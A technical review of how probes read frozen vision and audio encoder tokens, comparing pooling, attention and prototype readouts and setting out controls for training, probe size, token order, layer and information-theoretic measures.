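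Michalkiewicz and colleagues also tested images showing only the target. In the coloured task, every SigLIP readout scored at least 99.6% on these images, so clutter caused the failures on crowded ones. Other results are harder to interpret. The mean-pooled probe scored only 45.9% with CLIP on the coloured task and 49.2% with SigLIP on the colour-free one, where guessing gives 50%. These low scores may reflect the unfamiliar empty background, since the probes had trained only on crowded images.

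### The nuisance-to-signal ratio

To explain the failures, Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured how much each pooled vector responds to the target and how much to everything else. They first standardise each coordinate by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation. Let z be the standardised vector, with d coordinates. The signal S is the average change when an edit replaces image I with I′, which has a different label:

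S = average of (1/d) ‖z(I′) − z(I)‖².

For the nuisance N, they keep the target fixed and redraw the other objects 16 times. N is the variance of each coordinate across the 16 images, averaged over coordinates and scenes. The nuisance-to-signal ratio is N/S, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For SigLIP it rises with clutter under mean pooling and stays low under attention:

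| Distractors | Mean pooling, ratio | Mean pooling, accuracy | Attention, ratio | Attention, accuracy | Oracle, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 6.97 | 65.7% | 0.32 | 99.1% | 0.29 |
| 20–29 | 10.40 | 58.4% | 0.30 | 98.7% | 0.34 |
| 30–39 | 13.35 | 50.4% | 0.29 | 97.9% | 0.37 |
| 40 or more | 15.40 | 44.8% | 0.30 | 96.0% | 0.40 |

The target's small signal in the average isn't enough to explain these values. If pooling divided every coordinate by 100, the ratio would stay the same, because each coordinate's standard deviation would also fall by a factor of 100 and standardising would undo the change.

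A simple model shows what does matter. Suppose each object covers M of the N_p patches. Changing the target by a vector δ moves the average by (M/N_p)δ. If K distractors vary independently, each with total variance σ², they add a variance of K(M/N_p)²σ² to the average. The ratio is then

K(M/N_p)²σ² / [(M/N_p)²‖δ‖²] = Kσ²/‖δ‖².

The fraction of the image that each object covers cancels, leaving the number of distractors. Mean pooling hurts here because it mixes the target's small signal with variation from many other objects. In the experiment, the ratio grew 2.2-fold while the typical number of distractors roughly tripled, so the model predicts the direction but not the exact rate. Real tokens also share information through self-attention, and each edit changes at least one distractor along with the target.

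The squared distance between two independent draws is about twice their variance, so a ratio of 1 means that redrawing the distractors moves the vector about twice as far, in squared distance, as changing the label. The two changes move it equally far when the ratio is about 0.5. Mean pooling's ratios of 7 to 15 mean that redrawing the distractors moves the vector about four to six times as far, in unsquared distance, as changing the label.

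A probe can succeed even when the ratio is high, because the ratio averages over all features and a classifier can ignore most of them. Suppose one of SigLIP's 1,152 features is always +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the rest vary only with the distractors. The ratio would be close to 290, but a linear classifier could separate the classes without error using that one feature. The ratio therefore helps to explain a probe's low score, but it can't replace running the probe.

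### Two questions about one photograph

The natural-image task uses photographs that contain two objects of the same kind in different colours. One question might ask for the upper animal's colour and another for the lower one's, and a probe must answer both correctly. There are ten possible colours, so guessing both answers succeeds 1% of the time. Michalkiewicz and colleagues built 11,251 such pairs from existing annotations. For this task, the attention query comes from the encoder's embedding of the question, so the two questions can weight the patches differently.

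| Encoder | Question only | Summary vector | Mean pooling | Attention | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 2.3% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 17.0% | 33.0% |
| CLIP | 2.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 17.7% | 31.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2.3% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 25.4% | 37.8% |

Choosing patches based on the question raises accuracy about fourfold or more for each encoder. SigLIP's attention is concentrated on a few patches. The top patch gets 62% of the weight on average, and the weights are about as spread out as if five patches shared them equally.

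These scores come from classifiers with a hidden layer. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also tried linear classifiers, for which mean pooling and the summary vector scored only 0.9% to 1.8%. Those scores aren't evidence about what the vectors contain, because a linear classifier can't combine a word such as "upper" with the contents of the photograph. It receives an image vector z and a question vector t and computes W₁z + W₂t + b. For two questions about one image, W₁z is the same, so the outputs differ by W₂(t₁ − t₂) for any image. A hidden layer makes it possible in principle to combine the question with the image, but the classifier still has to learn to do so from about 18,000 training questions.

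The oracle's 33.0% is hard to interpret because the main text and the appendix describe its input differently. According to the main text, the oracle averages the full image's tokens inside the target's box. According to the appendix, its input is the box cropped from the image and stretched to 384 by 384 pixels. If the appendix is right, the encoder processed an enlarged picture of the object, with 729 tokens for it and no interference from its surroundings. Those tokens can contain details that the full image's tokens lack. The 33.0% would then not be an upper bound on what a probe could get from the full image, and it wouldn't show that the attention readout had missed information in the full image's tokens.

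The gap between 4.3% and 17.0% doesn't depend on the oracle, so this problem doesn't affect the main comparison. All the scores are also low because the annotated boxes and colours contain errors, many objects have more than one colour, and a probe must get two answers right to score at all.

### Could raw pixels do as well?

The oracle gives the classifier a few tokens from exactly the right place. In the clutter experiment, the pixels there show a coloured circle or triangle on a white background, which a small classifier could probably identify without any encoder. Since the colour and shape are already in the same patches, the encoder only has to preserve that information.

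Applying the same readouts to an encoder with random weights and to the raw patches would show how much the encoder contributes. Michalkiewicz and colleagues report neither control, so the oracle's 99.3% doesn't by itself show what SigLIP learned in pretraining. Their results do support the claim that global pooling loses information that the tokens contain, because that claim doesn't depend on how the information got there.

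In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) added small changes to chest X-rays and trained linear probes to distinguish the altered images from clean ones. They tested five encoders with three readouts: the summary vector, the average of all patch tokens, and the average of the tokens at the altered spot. They also trained a linear classifier on a 32 by 32 pixel window around that spot.

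They report AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random altered image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On one of their three datasets, the ranges across the five encoders were:

| Input to the classifier | Blur, 4 by 4 pixels | Fine grid pattern, 32 by 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | 0.500 | 0.500–0.527 |
| Average of all patch tokens | 0.500 | 0.500–0.533 |
| Tokens at the altered spot | 0.994–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |
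| Raw pixels around the spot | 0.498 | 1.000 |

Raw pixels do as well as the tokens on the grid pattern. The oracle's score therefore shows that the encoders preserved the pattern, but not that they made it easier to detect.

The blur result is suspicious for the opposite reason, because the probes seem too accurate. An encoder can't add information that the image lacks, yet linear probes on frozen tokens were almost perfect, while a ResNet-50 trained on the same pixel window reached only 0.685. The name of one checkpoint, BiomedCLIP, indicates that it takes inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. Its probe reached 0.998, even though the blurred area would have been smaller than a single pixel if the software shrank the original 1,024-pixel images to that size.

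Pooling the two classes differently could produce such a result. Muthyala and colleagues define the local average for altered images as the mean of the tokens that overlap the alteration, but they don't say which tokens they averaged for clean images. If they used more tokens for clean images, the probe could separate the classes by how much averaging had smoothed each vector. An oracle comparison is fair only if both classes use the same number of tokens, chosen by the same rule.

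Real lesions gave less extreme results. Probes on the tokens inside a lesion's bounding box reached an AUC of 0.899 to 0.991, compared with 0.562 to 0.862 for summary vectors and 0.680 to 0.841 for the average of all patches. The negative examples were random regions of equal size from images without that type of lesion. These regions can fall on a shoulder or outside the body, so the probe may have partly learned where lesions usually occur. Choosing negative regions from the same parts of the lungs as the lesions would remove this clue.

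### Checks without a marked target

Many datasets don't mark the object or region that determines the label. A mean-pooled linear probe can still be used to check roughly whether individual patches contain evidence for the correct class, because its class score is the average of its scores for those patches. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) applies image classifiers to each position before pooling and finds that evidence for the correct class can often still be detected at individual positions when averaging weakens it. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, the rate of detecting the correct class locally was substantially higher than ordinary accuracy.

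Finding the correct class at one patch is weak evidence by itself, because with many patches, one can easily match by chance. If the prediction at each of 196 patches were drawn independently and at random from 200 bird species, the correct species would appear at least once in 63% of images. Predictions at neighbouring patches usually agree, so the real rate of chance matches is lower, but a researcher still needs to measure it, for example by checking how often a randomly chosen wrong species appears.

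Another check is to train a later part of the system while the vision encoder stays frozen. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) does this with the vision language model Qwen3.5-27B. Given two views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, the model counted the blocks of every colour correctly for only 3.0% of objects. A probe on the visual features that enter its language model was correct for 65.0%. Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 examples raised the model's accuracy to 68.6%. The frozen visual features must therefore have contained much of the information needed to count the blocks, and the original model failed to use it.

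### Sounds that fill only part of a recording

Pooling causes similar problems in audio. An audio transformer divides a spectrogram, which plots sound by time and frequency, into patches. A ten-second recording gives a 64 by 8 grid of patch tokens. A dog's bark may affect only a few of them while traffic noise fills the rest, and the correct labels include both sounds.

In *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026, Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues compared eleven readouts on six frozen audio encoders. Their own readout uses prototypes, which are learned vectors that it compares with every token. For prototype pⱼ, it computes

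sⱼ = maxᵢ cos(pⱼ, hᵢ),

and a linear classifier receives these maximum scores. A bark that matches a prototype in one token gets the same score as one that matches equally well in fifty, so the surrounding traffic doesn't dilute it. Several prototypes can also respond to different sounds in the same recording, while single-query attention has to combine them in one average.

The following results are for EAT, one of the six encoders. AudioSet-20k has recordings with several labels and is scored by mean average precision, which measures how well the probe ranks the correct labels. The other two datasets have one label per recording and are scored by accuracy.

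| Dataset | CLS token | Multi-head attention | Prototypes | Whole encoder fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet-20k | 17.3 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 40.2 |
| ESC-50, environmental sounds | 75.3% | 89.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Speech Commands | 69.1% | 93.2% | 90.4% | 98.3% |

On AudioSet-20k, prototypes close 63% of the gap between the CLS probe and fine-tuning without changing the encoder. Across five multi-label datasets and all six encoders, they improve on the CLS probe by an average of 14.4 points. Overlapping sounds can't fully explain the CLS probe's poor results, since it also does much worse than attention when each recording has a single label. But overlap does seem to affect how prototypes compare with attention, since EAT's attention probe beats prototypes on both single-label datasets and does worse than them on AudioSet-20k.

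Prototypes also have many more trainable weights than a linear CLS probe, with ten per class on AudioSet-20k. Adding a hidden layer to EAT's CLS probe raised its score only from 17.3 to 20.6, so a larger classifier on the same vector recovers little of the difference. But none of the eleven readouts uses the known times of the sounds, so the comparison has no equivalent of the oracle. The frozen tokens may lack the information needed to close the remaining 8.5-point gap between prototypes and fine-tuning, or they may contain it and the readout still fails to use it.

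The choice of readout changes which encoder looks best. Averaged over the multi-label datasets, the encoder ASiT ranks second with the CLS token and last with prototypes. Attention doesn't always improve on the CLS token. For BEATs, another encoder, the CLS probe scores 24.7 on AudioSet-20k, multi-head attention 21.9, and prototypes 31.5. A researcher who tried only the CLS token and attention would have underestimated what BEATs' tokens contain, so low accuracy even with a second, more flexible readout can't establish that information is missing.

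## Training, probe size and layer as rival explanations of a result

Two probes on the same frozen tokens can score differently even when both have access to the same information. One may have trained too briefly, have more weights, or have received its tokens in the wrong order. A probe can also learn much of the task from the labels it is trained on. Most of these explanations take little compute to check because the encoder stays frozen.

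### A random order that beats the average

In one of Wang and Zhang's controls, the S4 decoder receives each image's patches in a new random order. Its expected output is then only G r_mean, the plain average multiplied by the sum of the position weights. Yet with MAE on ImageNet, the decoder scored 63.95%, while mean pooling scored 58.10%. Both scores varied by less than 0.1 points between seeds.

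A short argument shows why this is odd. Let ℓ(r) be the cross-entropy loss on an image when the linear classifier receives the vector r. This loss is convex in r, so its average over random orders can't be lower than its value at the average vector:

E[ℓ(r)] ≥ ℓ(E[r]) = ℓ(G r_mean).

If a trained random-order probe has classifier weights W, a mean-pooled probe with weights WG would have a loss at least as low on every image, including the test images. WG is the same size as W, so ordinary training of a mean-pooled probe could have found it. If the random-order probe really has the lower test loss, training gave the mean-pooled probe worse weights than it could have had.

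This is not a proof, because the inequality holds only for loss and Wang and Zhang report accuracy. A random order can produce the correct class for an image that would be misclassified from the average. One could test this directly, without further training, by computing WG from the trained random-order probe, applying it to the averaged tokens and measuring the accuracy. An accuracy near 64% would show that the average contained the information.

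The other encoders behave as the algebra predicts. The table shows the accuracy with new random orders minus the accuracy with mean pooling, in points:

| Encoder | CUB | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | +9.0 | +11.8 |
| BEiT | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Supervised ViT | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| DINOv2 | +0.4 | −0.9 |

Random orders produce large gains only with MAE, whereas a general benefit should appear with all four encoders. This suggests that MAE's average vector is poorly suited to this training recipe.

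### Feature scale and training length

The scale of the features is a likely cause. Wang and Zhang trained every probe with AdamW, an optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient. A feature that varies little between images needs a large weight, which takes many steps to reach. Averaging makes this worse because it can shrink the variation. If a feature varies independently across 196 patches with a standard deviation of 1, its average has a standard deviation of 1/14, or about 0.07. The S4 decoder can undo this shrinkage. A mode with a decay factor of 0.99 sums the 196 tokens with a total weight of about 86, before the decoder's other coefficients rescale the result. Each training step of the classifier can then change the class scores by more.

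The usual remedy is to standardise each feature before the classifier. MAE's released probing code does this with a batch-normalisation layer that has no trainable weights. Like a value projection after mean pooling, the layer adds no capacity, so any gain from it comes from easier training.

MAE's published score also points to the training recipe. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists it as 68.0% for the Base model, about 10 points above either of Wang and Zhang's simple probes. The original recipe trains the classifier for 90 epochs in batches of 16,384 images. Psomas and colleagues also trained for 90 epochs, in batches of 4,096, and their results in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* allow a comparison of three readouts under short and long training:

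| Readout of MAE on ImageNet | Wang and Zhang, 5 epochs | Psomas and colleagues, 90 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 56.7% | 67.7% |
| Mean pooling | 58.1% | 66.7% |
| Attention, one query | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Mean pooling leads the CLS token by 1.4 points in the short runs and trails it by 1.0 in the long ones. Attention pooling's lead over mean pooling falls from 9.6 points to 5.0. The recipes also differ in optimiser and probably in image augmentation, so training length alone may not explain these changes. The encoder is the same in both columns, so the changes must come from how the researchers trained and tested the probes.

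SSMProbe with a learned order reached 70.3% in five epochs. This was 12.2 points above mean pooling in the same runs, but only 3.6 points above mean pooling trained for 90 epochs, and below the 71.7% reached by a single attention query. SSMProbe would probably improve with longer training too, so its rank is unclear from these figures.

Epochs are a poor measure of how much training a probe has had. Wang and Zhang's five epochs of ImageNet in batches of 256 make about 25,000 updates, while the original recipe's 90 epochs in batches of 16,384 make about 7,000. But Wang and Zhang's steps are much smaller. Their learning rate starts at 0.001 and falls to zero along a cosine curve, so a weight can move only about 12.5 in total, even if every step goes in the same direction. On CUB there are only about 2,400 updates, and the most a weight can move is about 1.2. This smaller range fits the larger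 gaps on the fine-grained datasets, though other differences between the datasets could also produce them.

Probes that follow the same recipe may still train differently. *Stare at What You See* follows MAE with a base learning rate of 0.025, which gives a peak of 1.6 under the usual rule of scaling the rate with batch size. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), a study of why MAE works, also follows the recipe but uses a peak of 6.4. It builds each batch of 16,384 from 32 smaller batches, and the normalisation layer standardises each one separately. A good way to deal with this problem is to vary the probe's training, as the same study does. It evaluates its encoders with two probe recipes, one of 50 epochs and one of 90, and repeats the comparison without cropping or flipping the probe's training images. The advantage it attributes to masking persisted without this augmentation.

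Noise during training could also contribute to the random-order result. Each new order gives the classifier a slightly different vector for the same image, which makes chance patterns harder to fit. This matters more on CUB's small training set than on ImageNet, where a linear classifier trained for five passes over 1.3 million images has little opportunity to overfit. Adding noise of the same size to the average vector during training would measure the effect.

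Researchers can avoid most of these doubts for the CLS token and the plain average. If they store one vector per image, the training problem is convex, and a standard solver can bring it close to its optimum. For readouts with trainable parts, they should standardise the features, search the learning rate separately for each readout and train until the training loss stops falling. Psomas and colleagues searched 50 learning rates on their smaller datasets but used one fixed rate on ImageNet to save compute. The search should use held-out training images, since choosing the best of 50 by test accuracy would inflate the result. Ciernik and colleagues held out a fifth of the training images for this purpose.

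### Shuffled tokens

The Hugging Face version of MAE shuffles the patches and masks by dropping the last ones. It still returns shuffled tokens when masking is turned off, and the ids_restore index can be used to restore their original order. If a researcher leaves masking at the 75% used in pretraining, the encoder returns only 49 patch tokens, which can hurt any readout.

Forgetting to use ids_restore to return MAE's shuffled patches to their original order doesn't affect permutation-invariant probes, including SSMProbe, so the mistake can go unnoticed while it changes every order-dependent control in the same experiment. In Wang and Zhang's earlier results for MAE on CUB, the raster scan, the fixed random order and the new random orders all scored about 29%. In their current results, with the original patch order restored, they score 6.7%, 6.7% and 28.4%, respectively.

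The accidental shuffling had made the raster scan look better. With the correct order, the fixed scans fit the training labels closely but fail on new birds. Shuffling adds noise during training, which limits this overfitting. Correcting the order increases SSMProbe's lead over the raster scan on CUB from 28 points to 50, but its lead over new random orders, the more informative control, stays at 28.

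The corrected ImageNet figures are 63.6% for the raster scan, 63.4% for a fixed random order and 64.0% for new random orders. Reading MAE's patches row by row evidently gives this decoder almost no advantage over reading them at random. SSMProbe leads the best fixed scan by 5.5 points, and that comparison uses real scans of the image.

Shuffling the input tokens of a trained order-dependent probe can reveal the problem. On 256 CUB images, the raster probe fell from 14.5% to 5.5%, which confirms that it had learned from a consistent order. No change would mean either that the tokens were already shuffled or that the probe ignores order. Encoding one image twice and comparing the tokens position by position is even quicker.

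These small tests are also flawed because Wang and Zhang used the first 256 test images instead of a random sample. BEiT's diagonal scan scored 68.4% on the first 256 Cars images with one seed, but averaged 54.5% on the full test set over five seeds. The first images are apparently easier, and the learned order's lead over that scan is about 28 points on the full set, compared with 14 on the small sample. CUB's standard file list groups images by species, so the first 256 test images would cover only about nine of the 200 species. Testing a random sample of the same size would take no longer.

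### Probe size

Wang and Zhang trained two transformer probes that differ mainly in width, one with 0.99 million parameters and the other with 3.43 million, including a classifier for 1,000 classes. With MAE on CUB, the extra width raised accuracy from 61.0% to 70.1%. Widening the probe helped with all four encoders on both fine-grained datasets, and the gains of 2 to 10 points are at least as large as many of the differences between types of readout.

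Widening the probe adds parameters, but it also removes the smaller probe's 96-number bottleneck, which may explain part of the gain. To isolate the effect of capacity, a researcher can keep the width at 768 and vary the number of hidden units or layers.

Comparing probes of equal size is one way to rule out parameter count as the explanation for a difference in accuracy. Psomas and colleagues tested MAE on photographs of 100 aircraft models. A linear probe scored 41.7%, while efficient probing with 24 queries and a shortened output scored 61.2% with fewer parameters. Plotting accuracy against parameter count for each readout is better still, because a comparison at one size may favour one of them.

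Matching probes in size doesn't show which part of a probe produces its gain. DeepSets processes each patch token separately before pooling and has no explicit attention weights. With MAE, it scored 68.5% on ImageNet, slightly more than single-query attention, and 34.7% on CUB, where mean pooling scored 19.4%. Nonlinear processing of single tokens can therefore account for some gains that a researcher might credit to attention. The two explanations overlap, because a nonlinear network can weight patches implicitly by outputting values near zero for background patches.

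### Random seeds

SSMProbe averages 56.7% with MAE on CUB over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Assuming roughly normal variation, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 47% to 66%. This range includes the small transformer's 61.0%, so these five runs don't establish which probe is better.

A single poor run could explain the wide spread. For example, four runs at 60% and one at 43% would give an average of 56.6% and a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Other groups of five runs with the same settings averaged 60% to 62%, with standard deviations of 1 to 2 points. In such cases, the individual scores and the median are more informative than the average. They also show whether a method usually works well but sometimes fails, which matters to anyone who plans to train it only once.

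Papers should state how they handle failed runs. One of Wang and Zhang's scans of DINOv2 failed numerically at epoch 96 of 100. They reported leaving it out of the average, so readers know that the average covers four runs.

Ciernik and colleagues ran one configuration with five seeds and found standard deviations below 1 point on all 20 datasets. They then used single runs throughout. Single runs are reasonable for the configuration they tested, but other readouts may vary more, as SSMProbe does.

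### Which layer the probe reads

At DINOv2's third layer, SSMProbe reads the patch tokens and identifies 33.6% of CUB birds correctly, while a probe on the CLS token gets 6.9%. At the last layer, the CLS token is ahead by 7 points. DINOv2's image-level loss acts on the final CLS token, so that token need not summarize the image well after three of the twelve layers, though the patches already contain useful information by then. Comparing SSMProbe with mean pooling at the same layer would show how much of the early lead comes from ordering the patches.

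Other encoders show the same change with depth. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in linear probes on CLIP's ViT-L/14, the CLS token does worse than ordinary patch tokens in the middle layers but better in the last ones. Raghu and colleagues found that in a transformer trained through its CLS token, the CLS token and the averaged tokens did about equally well until the last several layers, where the average stopped improving.

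The readout also changes the apparent speed at which an encoder builds up class information. Psomas and colleagues probed four layers of MAE's Base model on ImageNet:

| Layer | Linear probe | Efficient probing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45.8% | 69.6% |
| 9 | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| 10 | 66.2% | 75.9% |
| 12 | 67.7% | 75.6% |

Between layers 6 and 12 of MAE, the linear probe gains 22 points and efficient probing, which pools with attention, gains 6. The attention results suggest that much of the evidence for identifying objects is already present at layer 6, spread over the patches in a form that a linear probe can't use well. Someone with only the linear results might conclude that, for most objects, this evidence doesn't appear until late in the network.

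### Reading all the layers at once

*Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies this question with a probe that takes the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens from every layer. This gives 24 vectors for a 12-layer encoder and 48 for a 24-layer one. A learned query with several heads gives each vector a weight that can change with the image, and a linear classifier receives the combined result. The study covers 20 datasets and nine encoders (supervised ViTs, DINOv2 and CLIP, in three sizes each).

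On average, this probe scored 5.5 points higher than a linear probe on the last layer's CLS token. The improvement combines several changes, but the study also includes intermediate versions. Averaging its results over the 20 datasets gives these gains over the same baseline:

| Vectors the probe reads | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token and patch average, last layer | 1.3 | 1.8 |
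| CLS token and patch average, all layers | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Every token of the last layer | not tested | 5.3 |

Adding earlier layers improves the linear probe by 2.5 points and the attentive probe by 3.7. Parameter count can't explain the attentive probe's improvement, because its size doesn't depend on how many layers it uses. But parameter count could explain part of its gain over the baseline, since with ten classes and a Base encoder, the attentive probe has 4.7 million parameters and the baseline has fewer than 8,000. The conference slides list the attentive probe at under 5% of the encoder's size, but the parameter counts in the study give about 5.5% for the Base model.

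Attention over all the last layer's tokens does nearly as well on average, with a gain of 5.3 points, but its gains vary more between datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it gains 30.3 points and the multi-layer probe gains 27.3. On Country-211, where the task is to name the country in which a photograph was taken, it loses 0.8 points and the multi-layer probe gains 5.0. The main argument for the multi-layer probe is therefore that it improves the average score on every dataset.

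Earlier layers help most on images unlike those used in pretraining. For facial expressions, the attentive probe gains 3.6 points with the last layer and 10.1 with all layers. On STL-10, a set of ordinary photographs of ten kinds of object, every version gains less than 0.1 points because the baseline already scores 99.3%.

Using more layers can also make a probe perform worse. A linear probe on all layers averages 2.0 points below the baseline on photographs of pet breeds, although it could match the baseline by setting the extra weights to zero. It likely overfits because there are fewer than 3,000 training images. The attentive probe overfits on PCAM, a set of tissue images where averaging dilutes the evidence because it lies in a small central region.

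With MAE's Base model, reading all layers raised accuracy by an average of 22.4 points over a probe on the last layer's patch average. Scale may again explain some of this gain. Ciernik and colleagues rescale every vector to length one, which doesn't remove components shared by all images. If such a component dominates MAE's average, the differences between images remain small. Attention over all of MAE's last-layer tokens still scored higher than the probe on all layers on most datasets. A hybrid that reads all the tokens of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 beat both on the four datasets where they tried it, so choosing among layers and choosing among patches seem to recover partly different information.

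### Control tasks and untrained encoders

Even a well-trained probe of known size may owe its accuracy to what it learned from its own labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this in language models. They gave every distinct word a random label and trained the probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as

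selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy, but the hidden-layer probe was much better at predicting random labels and was therefore less selective.

The idea doesn't transfer directly to photographs. A probe can reuse a label it memorised for a word when that word recurs in the test set, but every test photograph is new. If each photograph were given a random label, every probe would score at chance on the test set. Shuffling the names of the 200 CUB species wouldn't work either, because the classification problem would be the same under different names.

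A closer equivalent assigns whole species to groups. The real task could be to name a bird's family, and the control task to name its group after species are randomly assigned to groups that match the families in number and size. Photographs of one species always share a label, so a probe that recognises the species and memorises its group can succeed on new images. The difference between the two accuracies shows how much the probe benefits from similarities between related species that the encoder already represents. Training accuracy with a random label for each photograph is still a useful measure of the probe's capacity. A linear classifier on 768 features can fit any labels for up to 769 images in general position, and larger probes can usually fit more.

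To measure how much pretraining contributes, the researcher trains the same probes in the same way on an encoder with the same architecture but random weights. Suppose mean pooling scores 20% on the pretrained encoder and 3% on the untrained one, while a flexible probe scores 60% and 15%. Pretraining then adds 17 points under mean pooling and 45 under the flexible probe. The flexible probe beats mean pooling by 40 points on the pretrained encoder, but 12 of those points also appear without pretraining. The comparison needs several random encoders, because one set of random weights may be unusually good or bad.

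Wang and Zhang's frozen random scorer replaces the part of SSMProbe that orders the patches, but the tokens still come from a pretrained MAE, so it is not a substitute for an untrained encoder.

### The length of a description

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the vectors, and they ask how many bits the sender must transmit. In their online version, the sender divides the data into blocks. The first block of n₁ labels uses a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block:

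L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ).

The sum runs over the remaining images, yᵢ is the correct label of image i, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on all earlier blocks. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the sum, while a confident wrong one adds many bits.

In a two-class dataset of 1,000 images, the first block of 100 labels takes 100 bits, at 1 bit each. If probe A needs 0.5 bits per label for the next 300 and 0.3 for the last 600, its total code length is 100 + 150 + 180 = 430 bits. If probe B needs 0.9 bits per label for the next 300 and also 0.3 for the last 600, its total is 550 bits. The two probes reach the same final performance, but B's code is longer because B learned more slowly. On CUB, a uniform code for all 5,994 training labels takes about 45,800 bits, so a probe's code length can be stated as a fraction of that.

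This measure suits frozen vision encoders because they process each image only once. But the researcher must fix the settings in advance and retrain the readout, including its queries or scorer, from scratch for each block. An SSMProbe with a good final score but slow or unstable learning would receive a long code.

A more complex probe can have a shorter code length than a simpler one. Psomas and colleagues found that efficient probing closed 75% of the accuracy gap between a linear probe and a fine-tuned MAE with 5% of ImageNet's training images, and 50% with all of them. If its log loss follows the same pattern as its accuracy, efficient probing would have a shorter code than the linear probe despite its extra parameters.

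### Information and usable information

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) objected to the preference for simple or selective probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If the aim is to estimate how much information a representation R has about a label Y, they argued, researchers should use the best probe they can find. The mutual information is I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R). A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than H(Y|R), so

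I(R; Y) ≥ H(Y) − (expected log loss).

A better probe gives a tighter bound, and a deliberately weak one underestimates the information.

Pimentel and colleagues also pointed to the data processing inequality, which means that a pretrained encoder's tokens can't hold more information about a bird's species than the pixels do. An untrained encoder may preserve nearly all of that information, but in a form that is much harder to use. So mutual information is the wrong measure of what pretraining adds, though their objection is correct about how to estimate it.

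Xu and colleagues (2020) offered a definition that takes difficulty into account in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They choose a family V of allowed predictors and define

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

H_V(Y|R) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees R, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without R. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can increase the usable information. For example, an encoder can turn pixels into features that a linear classifier can separate.

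The definition of V should include the readout. Linear classifiers on the average token and linear classifiers on a single-query weighted average are different families, and the same tokens can have different usable information for each. Suppose a probe's log loss on CUB's test images is 1.7 bits. With 200 equally common species, H(Y) is 7.6 bits, so the tokens have at least 5.9 bits of usable information for that probe's family. Researchers need to check the probe's probabilities as well as its accuracy, because an overconfident probe can classify well and still have a high log loss.

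### When linear and nonlinear probes disagree

A linear probe can fail for a mathematical reason, as it does with object binding. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi, Ungar and Kording (2025) tested whether probes could predict from two patch tokens whether the patches belong to the same object. A probe that compares the tokens by multiplying them reached more than 90% accuracy and outperformed a linear one.

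A linear probe on two tokens x and y computes a score of the form f(x) + g(y). Suppose tokens of type A come from one object and tokens of type B from another. The scores then satisfy

S(A, A) + S(B, B) = S(A, B) + S(B, A),

because both sides contain the same four terms. The probe can't score both matching pairs above both mismatched ones, however clearly the tokens identify their objects. A product such as x·y has no such restriction. The linear probe's low score therefore partly reflects the form of the question. The same paper found the ability much weaker in encoders trained on ImageNet's labels than in self-supervised ones, which suggests that the multiplying probe didn't create it alone.

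Linear and nonlinear tests can also rank encoders differently. He and colleagues compared Large models trained with MAE and with MoCo v3, a self-supervised method that trains a summary vector. MoCo v3 had the higher linear probe score, but MAE did better whenever they tuned one or more of the last blocks. Tuning only the small network that processes each token separately in MAE's last block raised accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1%. This tuning changes encoder weights, so it isn't strictly probing, but it works much like adding a nonlinear network to a probe.

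### What to match, vary and report

| Possible cause | Match between readouts | Vary | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Images, augmentation and rule for stopping | Learning rate and length, for each readout | Updates, batch size, final training loss |
| Feature scale | Standardisation before the classifier | With and without it | Where in the probe it happens |
| Probe size | Parameters, in at least one comparison | Width, depth or number of queries | Parameters for the actual number of classes |
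| Chance | Seeds and test images | At least five seeds | Each score and any failed runs |
| Token order | Patches in their original places | Shuffled input | How the code restores the order |
| Layer | The same layer for every readout | Several depths | How the researcher chose the layer |
| The probe's own learning | Training recipe on every encoder | Untrained encoder, control task, amount of data | Accuracy, log loss and the gain over the untrained encoder |
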